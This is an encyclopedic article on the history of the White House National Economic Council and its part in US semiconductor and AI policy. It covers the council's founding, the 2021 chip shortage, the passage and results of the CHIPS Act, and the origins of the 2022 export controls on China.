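# The White House National Economic Council and US AI and chip policy

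## What the National Economic Council is, and its first work on technology, 1993 to 2020

The National Economic Council (NEC) is the White House body that coordinates economic policy across the United States government. President Bill Clinton created it in 1993, and every president since has kept it. Formally, the council consists of the president, the vice president, cabinet secretaries and senior advisers. In everyday use, "the NEC" means only the director, whose title is Assistant to the President for Economic Policy, and a staff of about twenty.

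Policy on semiconductors and artificial intelligence (AI) involves several of the departments that the National Economic Council (NEC) coordinates. The Commerce Department administers export controls, the rules that require a licence to sell certain goods or technology abroad, and runs the chip-factory subsidies of the 2022 CHIPS Act. The US Trade Representative investigates unfair trade practices and negotiates with foreign governments. The National Security Council (NSC), which coordinates foreign and security policy, and the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which advises the president on science and technology, also have a role. The NEC influences policy by running meetings and drafting the papers that reach the president, but it does not grant licences or fund factories itself. Outsiders see little of the meetings or papers, so a director's name on an announcement is weak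 evidence of who made the decision.

### What Clinton's order set up

Clinton created the National Economic Council (NEC) by signing *Executive Order 12835* (1993) on 25 January, five days after taking office. *National Economic Council* (Wartell, 2008) recounts that he had proposed a "National Economic Security Council" as a candidate. Sarah Rosen Wartell, who had worked on Clinton's NEC staff, wrote it as advice for the next president. The first director was Robert Rubin, a former co-chairman of the investment bank Goldman Sachs. In the Miller Center's *Robert Rubin Oral History*, Rubin says the purpose was to fix "a process problem". Clinton thought that George H. W. Bush had brought his security advisers together very effectively but had never done the same with his economic advisers.

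The order gives the council eighteen members. They are the president and vice president; the secretaries of State, Treasury, Agriculture, Commerce, Labor, Housing, Transportation and Energy; the heads of the Environmental Protection Agency, the budget office and the Council of Economic Advisers (CEA), the White House's economists; the Trade Representative; and the president's assistants for economic policy, domestic policy, national security and science. The secretary of defense is not among them, though the president may add members. In his *Remarks on the Establishment of the National Economic Council* (1993), Clinton emphasized this breadth, contrasting it with the traditional group of Treasury, the budget office and the CEA.

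The council has four functions under the order:

- to coordinate the making of economic policy, domestic and international;
- to coordinate economic advice to the president;
- to ensure that decisions and programmes match the president's stated goals, and that the government pursues those goals effectively;
- to monitor how departments carry out the president's economic agenda.

All departments and agencies, including those without a seat, "shall coordinate economic policy through the Council". They must also give it the information and help it requests, as far as the law allows. Another clause limits the council's role by keeping the Treasury secretary as the senior economic official and the president's chief spokesperson on the economy, and by leaving the budget to the budget director and economic analysis and forecasting to the CEA. Departments must therefore go through the council, but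 its director cannot overrule them. Rubin took care to observe the Treasury clause in public. In an interview for the Los Angeles Times' *When Worlds Collide* (1993) a month after the order, he called the NEC's role a coordinating one and named the Treasury secretary as the government's chief economic official.

### How an issue reaches the president

Keith Hennessey, who directed the NEC from 2007 to 2009 under George W. Bush, wrote the most detailed account of its routine. Hennessey (2010) uses the example of whether the president should support a $1 increase in the gasoline tax.

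NEC staff first establish that the question needs a presidential decision. An NEC deputy, or the special assistant who handles energy, then chairs a meeting of mid-level officials. The CEA explains what the tax would do to fuel consumption and oil imports. Treasury speaks on tax design, the budget office on the deficit, and the departments of Transportation, Energy and Agriculture on their constituencies. Hennessey counts at least eighteen people in the room, including lawyers, legislative staff and press officers. The NEC director next chairs a meeting of principals, meaning cabinet-level officials and senior White House advisers. Finally, the principals meet with the president. Hennessey guesses that senior officials spend 200 to 300 hours on a question before a 45-minute decision meeting, even when the question is easy. Many issues stop earlier. *The National Economic Council*, a briefing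 paper by Bledsoe and Mayer for incoming White House staff, explains that the principals can settle matters that do not need the president, and that a standing committee of deputies oversees the work between departments.

The president usually first reads about the issue in a decision memo. According to Wartell, the memo gives the background, the options, and an unbiased account of the advantages and drawbacks of each. Each adviser or agency then gives a recommendation with brief reasons, and the NEC's recommendation comes last. A cabinet secretary who still objects can ask to attach a dissent.

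Control of the memo is the director's main source of power and also the main temptation to favor their own view. Hennessey writes in *Should you be the next Larry Summers?* (2010) that the director "will have the pen" but is "just staff" compared with cabinet secretaries. The ideal director is therefore an honest broker, who presents every department's view fairly to the president, whatever the director's own view. Hennessey argues that secretaries who suspect the director of tilting the process will find a private route to the president, and the process will then fail. To prevent this, Rubin would invite Labor Secretary Robert Reich to the president's briefing to make his case in person when the two disagreed. When Commerce Secretary Ron Brown wanted to keep an issue within the Commerce Department, Rubin pointed out that Brown also had a seat in discussions of other departments' issues,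 and Brown agreed to share it.

A director who acts as an honest broker still has power over which issues the council discusses. In 1994 some officials wanted the NEC to debate monetary policy, but Rubin refused, arguing that a leak would damage the president's credibility with markets. The accounts of directors as honest brokers also come largely from former directors, who have reason to remember themselves as fair. Bledsoe and Mayer quote a harsher verdict from the political scientist Chris Dolan, that the first four directors used the council to maximise their own power.

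Once the president decides, the departments carry out the decision. Rubin wanted the NEC to stay out of operations. If the council settled on a trade agreement with Japan, for example, the Trade Representative negotiated it.

### Why the president's backing matters

Bledsoe and Mayer write that the NEC controls an issue "if and only if" the president agrees that it should. Disputes over which White House council should handle an issue go to the chief of staff. Rubin credits Clinton with making the arrangement work. Before the inauguration, Clinton asked Rubin to call a meeting on the North American Free Trade Agreement specifically to put the new council to use. Afterwards, when people tried to go around the council, Clinton sent them back to it.

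Health care shows how easily an issue can move out of the NEC's control. Clinton developed the 1994 health plan outside the NEC. Under George W. Bush, the NEC ran the health policy process, with one adviser who also covered Social Security. Barack Obama's early NEC had three health specialists but, as far as Hennessey could tell from outside, did not run the process that produced Obama's health policy. A staff title therefore doesn't establish that the NEC controls an issue, and this also applies to the technology titles it acquired later.

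The three members of the Council of Economic Advisers (CEA) and their staff, mostly academics on leave, provide the White House with data, forecasts and analysis of each option's likely effects. NEC staff consider that analysis alongside law, politics and the practical limits of the bureaucracy. The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) handles research funding and the technical substance of science policy, and its director sits on the NEC as the president's science adviser.

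The NEC has a much smaller staff than the NSC. During the 2016–17 transition, Hennessey's *What is a White House policy council and what does it do?* put the NEC staff at 15 to 25 and the NSC's at about 350. The councils also differ in authority. At a 1999 gathering of former officials, transcribed in Daalder and Destler's *International Economic Policymaking and the National Security Council* (2000), the former Kennedy adviser Carl Kaysen observed that a president can settle a security question by declaring where the national interest lies. In domestic economic policy, cabinet officers have their own claims and closer ties to Congress. Chip policy involves both security and domestic economic policy, so which council runs a meeting can affect which arguments carry weight.

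James Tobin and Robert Solow, both Nobel laureates who had served at the CEA, opposed the NEC as redundant and a threat to the CEA's role. The Christian Science Monitor's *Clinton Gives New Council Wide Scope on Economy* raised the possibility that the council would overshadow the CEA's chair, Laura Tyson, and the Treasury secretary, Lloyd Bentsen. A later commentary in Obserwator Finansowy argued that economic decisions need no counterpart to the NSC because they seldom involve secrets or great urgency, and that the council worked under Clinton only because of Rubin's exceptional skill.

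Rubin replied to Tyson that CEA chairs had often been absent when presidents made decisions, and that the NEC would ensure she was present for all of them. Smaller departments also wanted to be included. Bowman Cutter, Rubin's deputy, told the 1999 gathering that many agencies wanted the NEC because Treasury would otherwise never have consulted them. The council nearly disappeared in the transition of 2000–01. Joshua Bolten, the incoming deputy chief of staff, fought to keep it because he had once worked in the Trade Representative's office and found it hard to learn what the administration's policy on a given subject was. The council's survival does not by itself refute its critics, and their point about Rubin fits the evidence that its influence varies with the people involved and the president. Their premise about secrecy and urgency holds up less well now, because it fits taxes and farm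 subsidies better than decisions about Chinese telecoms equipment, where the evidence often includes intelligence.

### One deputy, two councils

International economics was the obvious area for conflict between the NEC and NSC. During the 1992–93 transition, either Tony Lake, the incoming national security adviser, or his deputy, Sandy Berger, suggested that the councils share one international economic staff. Rubin could not remember which of them it was. The Brookings Institution (2016) describes the shared staff as "dual-hatted", meaning that it reported to the heads of both councils. Cutter added a practical motive, which was that Clinton was cutting White House posts and a shared staff required fewer.

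Rubin thought the arrangement worked very well. Cutter, who oversaw it, agreed that the leaders rarely fought. But he remembered that the rest of the NSC regarded the staff as outsiders, which caused constant trouble with logistics.

George W. Bush gave the arrangement its later form, in which a single deputy for international economics served both the NEC director and the national security adviser. Bush said he wanted to keep "the economic people" from running off with foreign policy, and vice versa. According to Wartell, the deputy in practice worked mostly with the NSC, where the international economic team had its offices. Wartell had an interest in saying so, having wanted the next president to move the post towards the NEC, but the difference in size between the two staffs makes the claim plausible. The title alone therefore doesn't show which council the post's later holders, who dealt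 with chip exports to China, mainly worked for.

### Innovation and manufacturing under Obama

The NEC worked on technology from the beginning. Rubin singled out Tom Kalil, the staff member for technology, as unusually good at combining policy with politics. Kalil returned under Obama, this time at OSTP, which worked closely with the NEC.

The NEC and OSTP published *A Strategy for American Innovation* in September 2009 and revised it twice. The first edition tied the 2009 economic stimulus to research, education and infrastructure, and restated Obama's goal of raising national spending on research and development to 3% of gross domestic product. The CEA co-wrote the 2011 edition. By 2015 the strategy had nine priority areas, including advanced manufacturing and new frontiers in computing. The documents brought together programmes that departments and research agencies funded and ran. In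 them, the NEC framed technology as a matter of growth and jobs, but because the offices wrote them jointly, they don't show which office originated a given idea.

The council had a more definite role in manufacturing. In June 2011 Obama launched the Advanced Manufacturing Partnership, a group of companies, universities and federal agencies led by Andrew Liveris of Dow Chemical and Susan Hockfield of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The president's outside council of science advisers, which OSTP supports, had proposed the idea. That December Obama created a White House Office of Manufacturing Policy, with NEC director Gene Sperling and Commerce Secretary John Bryson as co-chairs. The partnership's 2012 report called for a national network of manufacturing institutes, where firms and universities would share the cost of developing new production methods. The first institute opened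 that August in Youngstown, Ohio, to work on 3D printing, and Congress wrote the network into law in 2014. A later institute in North Carolina worked on semiconductors for power electronics. The Defense and Energy departments supplied most of the federal money, and an office in the Commerce Department coordinated the network.

This was small-scale industrial strategy, meaning deliberate government support for chosen industries. The Obama White House turned to the chip industry itself in its last months and gave the work to its science advisers. A group led by John Holdren, the OSTP director, and Paul Otellini, a former chief executive of Intel, produced the advisers' January 2017 report on keeping American leadership in semiconductors.

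The NEC's one substantial Obama-era document on AI, *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy*, appeared on 20 December 2016. It followed a more general October report on AI from OSTP's side of the White House. Five officials signed the December report: Jason Furman of the CEA, Holdren, Cecilia Muñoz of the Domestic Policy Council, the chief technology officer Megan Smith, and the NEC director, Jeffrey Zients. It cited estimates that 9% to 47% of American jobs were under threat over the next decade or so. The high figure came from Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University, who rated whole occupations by how readily machines could do them. The low one came from researchers at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, who looked at the separate tasks within each job and found that most jobs include some that are hard to automate. Using the Oxford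 ratings, the CEA calculated that 83% of jobs paying under $20 an hour would come under pressure from automation, against 4% of those paying over $40.

The signatories recommended investing in AI for its benefits, educating and training people for future jobs, and helping workers through the change. The help for workers included stronger unemployment insurance, a higher minimum wage and more bargaining power. With a month left in office, the signatories could carry out very little of this. The CEA produced the numbers. Zients's signature shows that the NEC endorsed the programme, but not how much of it the NEC wrote.

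### Cohn, Kudlow and Navarro

Donald Trump's first NEC director was Gary Cohn, another Goldman Sachs executive. Cohn steered the 2017 tax cut from start to finish, and Bledsoe and Mayer count it as the main success of Trump's first two years. But Trump had given trade to a rival of Cohn's, Peter Navarro, an economist who favoured tariffs and a hard line on China. Navarro became head of a new National Trade Council in January 2017, and in April it became the Office of Trade and Manufacturing Policy. In September the White House placed that office under the NEC, so on paper Navarro reported to Cohn. Trump intervened, and by early 2018 Navarro was independent again.

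In March 2018 Trump announced tariffs on steel and aluminium under Section 232, a law that allows tariffs on imports that threaten national security. Cohn, who had opposed them, resigned within days over what Stash's *Trump Chooses Larry Kudlow as Economic Adviser* (2018) called differences with the president on trade policy. An honest broker can stay after losing an argument, but Cohn had also lost control of the process.

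Larry Kudlow, a television commentator and free trader who had criticised the steel tariffs in print, took over in April. By then Trump had ordered the first tariffs on China under Section 301, which allows the government to respond to another country's unfair trade practices after an investigation by the Trade Representative. Robert Lighthizer, who held that post, was responsible for the investigation into China's treatment of American technology and intellectual property. In May 2018 Kudlow and Navarro travelled to Beijing in a delegation led by the Treasury secretary, Steven Mnuchin. From August 2018 the Section 301 tariffs covered Chinese semiconductors. Kudlow's most visible role was defending the policy on television, though not always in the president's terms. In May 2019 he conceded that Americans bore part of the cost of the tariffs, which Trump had said China was paying.

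Trump's personal role was clearest in the case of ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment. In April 2018 the Commerce Department barred it from buying American parts for seven years because it had broken a settlement over illegal sales to Iran and North Korea. ZTE depended on American chips and halted its main operations. In May Trump tweeted that he was working with China's president, Xi Jinping, to get the company back into business, and that he had instructed the Commerce Department to do so. Kudlow told viewers that ZTE would still be punished. In June the department agreed to lift the ban in return for a $1 billion fine and new management. Nothing in this sequence suggests that the NEC ran a policy process before the president decided.

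Kudlow was somewhat more involved in policy on Huawei, a much larger Chinese telecoms company. The Commerce Department put Huawei on its export blacklist in May 2019. After meeting Xi in Osaka that June, Trump said that American companies could go on selling to it. Kudlow said the next day that this was not a general amnesty and that the department would license only sales that posed no security risk. In July he brought the heads of chip and technology companies, including Intel, Qualcomm and Micron, to the White House, where they asked Trump for timely licensing decisions. Putting an industry's case before the president was recognisable NEC work, but it came two months after the blacklisting. *Economics Belongs in the NSC*, a commentary from CSIS, a Washington research institute, criticised the White House for failing at the outset to weigh security against commercial interests and the needs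 of rural broadband users. It also objected to the administration's decision to move economic expertise out of the NSC.

Like Cohn before him, Kudlow never gained control over trade. By 2020 the NEC's staff chart listed Navarro as the director's equal, an arrangement that Bledsoe and Mayer call unprecedented in the council's history.

The first Trump White House relied mainly on OSTP for AI policy. Trump's February 2019 executive order on American leadership in AI gave the coordinating role to a committee of the National Science and Technology Council, which OSTP runs. The NEC director, OSTP and the Domestic Policy Council were to help the budget office write guidance for agencies on regulating AI. The NEC director also had a seat on the National Council for the American Worker, which Trump created in July 2018 to improve job training as automation and AI changed the economy. Its co-chairs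 were the secretaries of Commerce and Labor, the domestic policy adviser and Ivanka Trump.

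## From the chip shortage to the CHIPS Act, 2021 to 2024

Joe Biden took office in January 2021 during a worldwide shortage of semiconductors. His first NEC director was Brian Deese, who had been a deputy director of the council under Obama and then run sustainable investing at the asset manager BlackRock. Deese spent much of the next two years on the shortage and then on the bill that became the CHIPS Act.

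### The shortage

When the pandemic moved work and school into the home, demand for electronics outgrew the supply of chips. The White House's review, whose opening appears in NDTA's *Building Resilient Supply Chains, Revitalizing American Manufacturing, and Fostering Broad-Based Growth*, also lists extreme weather in February 2021 as a cause. Lockdowns in Malaysia worsened the shortage later that year. According to *When the Chips Are Down* (Fazili and Harrell, 2021), manufacturers also prolonged the shortage by ordering more chips than they needed or hoarding them, because chipmakers could not tell real demand from panic buying and hesitated to fill the orders.

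Carmakers suffered most visibly. In September 2021, AlixPartners' *Shortages related to semiconductors to cost the auto industry $210 billion* (2021) forecast that the industry would lose production of 7.7 million vehicles worldwide that year, about twice the consulting firm's May forecast. Michigan's governor, Gretchen Whitmer, later put the American share at 2.2 million (The Washington Times, 2022).

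The NEC could not allocate chips, but it could bring companies together. On 12 April 2021 Deese, the national security adviser Jake Sullivan and Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo held a video meeting with chipmakers, carmakers and technology companies, which Biden briefly joined. According to a White House summary, the remedies they discussed included better demand forecasts and more openness about supplies. A chip passes through several companies before it reaches a car, and none of them sees the whole chain. The government could collect information that the companies would not share with one another.

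Raimondo and Deese held another meeting on 23 September. The same day the Commerce Department asked producers, users and middlemen to voluntarily report their inventories, demand and deliveries within 45 days. Commerce and the State Department also set up an alert system for pandemic closures at chip plants abroad. The White House's *Readout of Biden Administration Convening to Discuss and Address Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2021) repeated the administration's view that industry had to take the lead.

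The survey showed that manufacturers held five days' supply of chips on average, down from 40 before the pandemic. Fazili and Harrell credited the meetings with getting chipmakers to work more closely with customers such as General Motors. But they were White House officials describing their own work, and General Motors already had reasons to find chips. A new chip factory takes years to build, so the meetings could at best improve the distribution of existing supply, and the five-day figure was more useful as an argument for subsidies.

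### The 100-day review

In February 2021 Biden signed Executive Order 14017, which ordered a 100-day review of the supply chains for semiconductors, large batteries, critical minerals and pharmaceuticals. The order made the NEC director and the national security adviser jointly responsible for coordinating the work. The departments wrote the reports. Commerce produced the semiconductor chapter, and Raimondo presented its findings at the White House on 8 June, according to I-Connect007's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Statement on Biden-Harris Administration 100 Day Supply Chain*.

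Sameera Fazili, an NEC deputy director who had also worked there under Obama, was responsible for supply chains. *Industrial Policy Synergies* (Fazili, Rahman and Wu, 2023) describes her job as managing the response to crises in industries from microelectronics and shipping to baby formula. This role made her the council's main official on the chip shortage.

The chapter reported that Taiwan accounted for 92% of the world's leading-edge chip production. The review recommended at least $50 billion of public money for domestic semiconductor manufacturing and research. King & Spalding's *Semiconductor Manufacturing and Advanced Packaging*, a law firm summary, explains that the review also accepted that the United States could not make everything it needed, and criticised earlier governments for failing to organise supply chains with allies. Goodman, in *Assessing the White House 100-Day Supply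 Chain Review*, called the report "breathtaking in scope and ambition" but pointed to unresolved tensions, including one between resilience and efficiency. Resilience requires spare capacity and second suppliers, which cost money even in years without disruption.

The administration also created a Supply Chain Disruptions Task Force to deal with immediate bottlenecks. The secretaries of Commerce, Transportation and Agriculture led it, and the White House listed the NEC among four White House bodies that would work with them. In November 2023 Biden set up a longer-term body, the Council on Supply Chain Resilience. Its co-chairs were the national security adviser and the NEC director, Lael Brainard, a former vice chair of the Federal Reserve who had succeeded Deese. The council monitored and reviewed supply chains, while the departments kept control of grants and tariffs. In December 2024 Brainard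 presented the government's first four-yearly supply chain review (Brainard, 2024, *Remarks by National Economic Advisor Lael Brainard on Making America's Supply Chains*).

### Deese's case for industrial strategy

Deese presented the administration's reasoning in a series of speeches. In the first and bluntest, in June 2021, he argued that China and other countries were playing by different rules and that public investment "to shelter and grow champion industries" was a fact of the 21st century. The Atlantic Council's *The White House's case for crafting a new industrial strategy* (2021) reports his estimate that the administration's proposals would cost about 1% of gross domestic product a year.

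He gave a fuller version in New York the following April. The government should invest, in the argument of Deese (2022), in *Remarks on a Modern American Industrial Strategy*, where private industry has not met the country's core economic and security interests on its own. He and his colleagues described several ways in which this happens:

- Companies economise on resilience. A second supplier costs money now, and much of the benefit in a crisis goes to customers and the wider economy.
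- A foreign government can cut off an input or control most of its supply. Deese's example was China's estimated 85% share of rare-earth refining.
- Companies wait for one another. Nobody wants to produce clean hydrogen before there are pipelines and buyers, and buyers will not commit themselves before there is hydrogen.
- Research and production improve each other, so a country that loses its factories may later lose its technical lead.

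Public money was supposed to "crowd in" private investment by covering enough of the extra cost or risk for a company to go ahead with its own money. Commerce later awarded Samsung, for example, about $4.7 billion towards Texas factories costing $37 billion, or 12.8% of the total. In a Cleveland speech, *Remarks on Executing a Modern American Industrial Strategy*, Deese (2022) predicted that Biden's economic laws would lead to $3.5 trillion of public and private investment over a decade. He thought building quickly might be the hardest part of carrying out the strategy.

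Deese acknowledged the old objection that governments are bad at picking winners, and conceded that badly designed intervention could be wasteful and even corrupting. He answered that the government would support a whole industry, and that individual companies would still "rise and fall on their own merits". This distinction is hard to maintain in advanced chipmaking, because only three companies, Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), Samsung and Intel, make the most advanced processors in volume. When Biden left office, four companies held more than four-fifths of the direct funding that Commerce had awarded for factories.

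Another objection was that allied countries would outbid one another with subsidies. Deese replied that the world was still far from investing too much in semiconductors.

### Getting the law through Congress

Congress had begun work on chip subsidies before Deese arrived. Senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and John Cornyn, a Republican, introduced a $52 billion bill in June 2020. The defence authorisation act for 2021 then created a subsidy programme but did not fund it. In February 2021 members of both parties met Biden in the Oval Office and asked him to help them fund it. The NEC took the central idea of the CHIPS Act from Congress and added a wider economic argument for it.

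The Senate passed its version by 68 votes to 32 in June 2021, and the House passed a different one in February 2022. The most detailed account of what the White House did next is IBJ's *Bumps, bipartisanship in long fight for semiconductor bill*, an Associated Press story based on interviews with eleven administration and congressional officials. From March 2022, Deese, Raimondo, the chief of staff Ron Klain and the legislative director Louisa Terrell met every Thursday morning to plan strategy, sometimes joined by Sullivan. The White House recorded 85 meetings and events with companies and other interested groups in roughly the first seven months of 2022. By her own count, Raimondo had about 300 meetings or calls with lawmakers over 18 months. The administration also recruited former Trump officials, including Robert Lighthizer and two former national security advisers, to help win Republican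 votes.

On 30 June the Senate Republican leader, Mitch McConnell, threatened to block the bill unless Democrats abandoned a separate tax and spending package. The Thursday group had decided that morning to ignore any such threat and keep working with the Republicans who supported the bill. In July Raimondo announced that the administration would accept a smaller bill with the chip money intact. E&E News' *Biden admin pushes slimmed-down innovation bill* called her the administration's point person in the negotiations. Deese made his most visible appearance on 25 July, when he opened Biden's video meeting with chief executives and union leaders.

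McConnell stopped blocking the chip bill after Senator Joe Manchin, a Democrat, appeared to sink the separate package. The Senate passed the bill by 64 to 33 on 27 July. Four hours later Manchin announced a deal to revive the package, and many Republicans felt cheated. The House still passed the chip bill the next day, by 243 to 187, with 24 Republicans in favour. Biden signed it on 9 August.

Raimondo has a stronger claim than Deese to credit for the final votes. Security arguments also mattered a great deal to Republicans. TIME's *How a Closed-Door National Security Briefing Convinced Senators to Pass the Chips* called a classified briefing in mid-July pivotal. The White House's *Readout of Congressional Briefing on National Security Impact of Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2022), which covered a similar briefing in April, named Raimondo, Sullivan, and officials from the Defense Department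 and the National Science Foundation, but not Deese. The NEC helped keep the campaign going for months and organised support from business.

The law appropriated $52.7 billion for chips. Commerce received $39 billion for factories and $11 billion for research and development, and the Defense Department received $2 billion. Companies could also claim a tax credit worth 25% of their investment in chip factories and chipmaking equipment. Congress raised the credit to 35% in 2025. Companies do not need an award from Commerce to claim it, but they must begin construction by the end of 2026. The widely quoted figure of $280 billion also includes the law's much larger science programmes.

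### Who ran the programme

On 25 August 2022 Biden signed Executive Order 14080, which created a CHIPS Implementation Steering Council. The directors of the NEC and OSTP and the national security adviser were its co-chairs, and thirteen other senior officials were members. The order, in the White House text, gave agencies six priorities:

- protecting taxpayers' money;
- meeting economic, environmental and security needs;
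- securing long-term leadership in microelectronics;
- attracting private investment;
- spreading the benefits, through union jobs and opportunities for small and minority-owned businesses among other things;
- strengthening regional clusters of manufacturers and suppliers.

The order also did not change any department's legal powers. Congress had given the commerce secretary the power to make factory awards, so the steering council could coordinate policy but had no authority to choose which companies received money.

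Aaron "Ronnie" Chatterji, Commerce's chief economist, moved to the NEC as White House coordinator for CHIPS implementation. He was to oversee the steering council's work, according to *White House Names 6 Leaders to Oversee CHIPS for America Program Implementation* (Edwards, 2022). Michael Schmidt, from the Treasury, became director of the CHIPS Program Office at Commerce. The White House account of the steering council's first meeting reflects this division of labour. Deese spoke about coordination between agencies, Sullivan about geopolitical competition, and Chatterji about the process, while Raimondo presented the plan for distributing the money.

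Commerce invited applications for factory projects in February 2023 and had received 92 full applications by the June 2024 deadline. Its staff signed a preliminary agreement with a promising applicant, checked the company's finances and plans, and then negotiated a contract. Commerce would pay in stages as the company reached agreed construction and production milestones. By January 2025 it had awarded $30.7 billion in direct funding and $5.5 billion in loans to 19 companies for 40 projects, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act* (2026).

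### What the money has produced

The two chip plants furthest along are both in Maricopa County, Arizona. *Where the CHIPS Fall*, a study by Wu and Liu for the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, dates large-volume production at TSMC's new plant to the last quarter of 2024 and at Intel's to the last quarter of 2025. Other large projects have fallen behind.

| Company | Original award | Progress by mid-2026 |
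|---|---|---|
| Intel | $7.9 billion | Arizona plant in production; Ohio opening moved from 2026 to 2030 |
| TSMC | $6.6 billion, plus $5 billion in loans | First Arizona plant in production; second moved forward from 2028 to 2027 |
| Micron | $6.2 billion | First New York plant moved from 2028 to 2030 |
| Samsung | $4.7 billion | Plant in Taylor, Texas, missed its planned 2024 start |

*Commerce Needs Plan to Meet CHIPS for America R&D Requirements* (2026), by Congress's auditors at GAO, reports mixed progress. By April 2026 Commerce had paid out $13.1 billion. Intel had received $7.9 billion of that, mostly because the Trump administration removed Intel's remaining milestones when it converted the company's grants into shares. Eleven other companies had reached 24 milestones, all by their contractual deadlines, but nine of the 125 outstanding milestones were behind their expected dates.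 The research programme has fared worse, because Commerce under Trump cancelled awards worth $7.8 billion of the $11 billion Congress had provided.

Private investment rose sharply, but it is hard to tell how much of the rise the CHIPS Act caused. In constant prices, spending on factory construction in the United States rose from an annual rate of $70 billion in mid-2021 to almost $150 billion in mid-2024. Those figures cover every kind of factory, and Congress had also passed large subsidies for clean energy and infrastructure. TSMC announced its Arizona project in May 2020 and broke ground in April 2021, more than a year before the act became law.

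Erten, Stiglitz and Verhoogen (2025), in *Employment Impacts of the CHIPS Act*, estimated the law's effect on jobs by comparing counties that already had semiconductor plants with counties that had other high-tech industry. They also compared counties that had chip factories with those that had only other semiconductor facilities. Employment began to diverge when the Senate passed its bill in June 2021, which suggests that companies hired in expectation of the subsidies. Scaled to the whole country, the two comparisons imply 15,000 to 16,000 additional semiconductor jobs, well below the industry's forecast of 42,000. A further 15,000 to 30,000 jobs appeared in related sectors, mainly construction.

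Wu and Liu compared Maricopa County with a weighted combination of similar counties. They found about 26,500 additional jobs in 2025, most of them in construction, wholesale trade and technical services. Semiconductor manufacturing showed no measurable net gain, because TSMC was hiring while Intel was cutting staff. The federal grants come to about $550,000 per additional job, or close to $1 million with the tax credits. Earlier studies of economic stimulus found costs of $22,000 to $125,000 per job.

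Those figures undermine the claim that the CHIPS Act was an efficient way to create jobs. They are less useful for judging its security purpose, which was to get advanced chips made outside East Asia. They also cover less than a quarter of the investment that TSMC and Intel have announced for the county, so the cost per job should fall as more production starts.

### Conditions, delays, Intel and customers

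Critics complained that the administration attached too many social aims to an industrial programme. Companies seeking more than $150 million had to plan childcare for their workers, and applicants had to show how they would involve small and minority-owned businesses. Raimondo defended the childcare rule on practical grounds, arguing that companies could not find enough workers unless they recruited more women. Congress had also required applicants to invest in workers and communities, so Commerce could not have dropped the subject altogether. But the law did not prescribe every detail, and the White House had added priorities through Executive Order 14080. The Congressional Research Service suggests that fewer criteria could speed up reviews but reduce accountability. In the delays it examined, companies blamed late federal money, shortages of skilled workers and weak demand, and did not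 cite childcare. Commerce has since removed childcare requirements from some awards.

The complaint that the programme was slow has better support. Commerce completed its first final award, to the small chipmaker Polar Semiconductor, in September 2024, more than two years after Biden signed the law. TSMC cited uncertainty over its award when it postponed its second Arizona plant. The administration justified the pace by saying that protecting taxpayers came first among the order's priorities, and that careful checks and staged payments would do this. But the delay also created a risk, because Polar was the only company with a final contract before the November 2024 election. Commerce signed the others in the administration's last weeks and left most of the payments to a successor that disliked the programme.

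Permits also took time. Deese had warned in April 2022 about slow building, but Congress did not exempt most of the funded projects from federal environmental review until October 2024. Micron's New York plant still needed a review because the company planned to fill in more than 200 acres of wetland.

Intel received the largest award despite having lost ground to TSMC for years. Commerce chose it because it was the only American company that both designed and manufactured leading-edge processors, so a programme meant to reduce dependence on Taiwan could hardly leave it out. *Why the CHIPS Act Fell Short of Its Strategic Promise* (Pollard and Brown 2026), published by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute, objects that Intel could spend its money on things other than manufacturing. That criticism fits the terms as the Trump administration rewrote them in August 2025 better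 than the original contract, which tied payment to milestones. The original contract limited the public loss, since Intel had received only about $2.2 billion by the time of the rewrite, but it could not make the company competitive.

Intel's troubles in Ohio point to the limits of subsidies. The company blamed its Ohio plant's delay partly on market demand, and in July 2025 it warned that it might cancel the plant if it could not find more customers. Deese had argued that the world needed far more chip factories, and the AI boom has largely proved him right. TSMC brought its second Arizona plant forward because of demand for AI chips, but the customers behind that demand mostly wanted TSMC's chips. The CHIPS Act made it cheaper to build a factory in the United States, and Commerce considered each applicant's likely customers before making an award, but neither Commerce nor the NEC could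 make anyone buy from Intel.

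## China restrictions and AI orders under Biden, 2021 to January 2025

While Deese and Raimondo sought money for American chip factories, other officials, mainly at the NSC, were preparing to limit the chips and chipmaking machines China could buy. Their plan became the export controls of October 2022.

### How the chip controls began

Tarun Chhabra, the NSC's senior director for technology and national security, was one of the main designers of the controls. He and several colleagues, including Jason Matheny, Ben Buchanan and Saif Khan, had worked at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, where they wrote papers arguing for controls on China's access to advanced chips and the tools that make them. According to WIRED's *Inside the Biden Administration's Gamble to Freeze China's AI Future*, some officials thought that a powerful AI system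 might help build better ones, so a small national lead could quickly become a large one. Others worried about specific dangers, such as automated hacking, or about Chinese supercomputers that could help design hypersonic missiles.

The NSC staff had an initial plan by late 2021, and Biden approved the controls by early 2022. Former officials told The Wire China for *Walling Off China* (2025) that he wanted them narrow and urged his team to "use a scalpel". Talks with Japan and the Netherlands, which make essential chipmaking equipment, moved slowly. In August 2022 China held large military exercises around Taiwan after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited, and the White House decided to act without waiting for its allies. The Commerce Department published the rules on 7 October. Japan and the Netherlands agreed in January 2023 to restrict their own companies.

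The White House initiated the rules, and Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security wrote and administered them. Alan Estevez, who ran the bureau, told WIRED that Chhabra and Matheny told him over breakfast they were planning something big and needed his help.

Sullivan, the national security adviser, called the approach "small yard, high fence". In The Wire China's *Jake Sullivan on Keeping Ahead of China*, he explained that the government would strictly control a few technologies with serious military uses and leave other trade alone. Earlier administrations had tried to keep China a couple of generations behind in chips, but Sullivan wanted "as large of a lead as possible". The two ideas are in tension, because a government that wants the largest possible lead will keep finding more technologies to control.

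### What the rules restricted

The October 2022 rules required a licence to sell China the most powerful AI chips, and Commerce would normally refuse one. The rules applied to chips made abroad with American technology as well as to exports from the United States. They also restricted the equipment Chinese factories could get for making advanced chips and the help American citizens and residents could give them.

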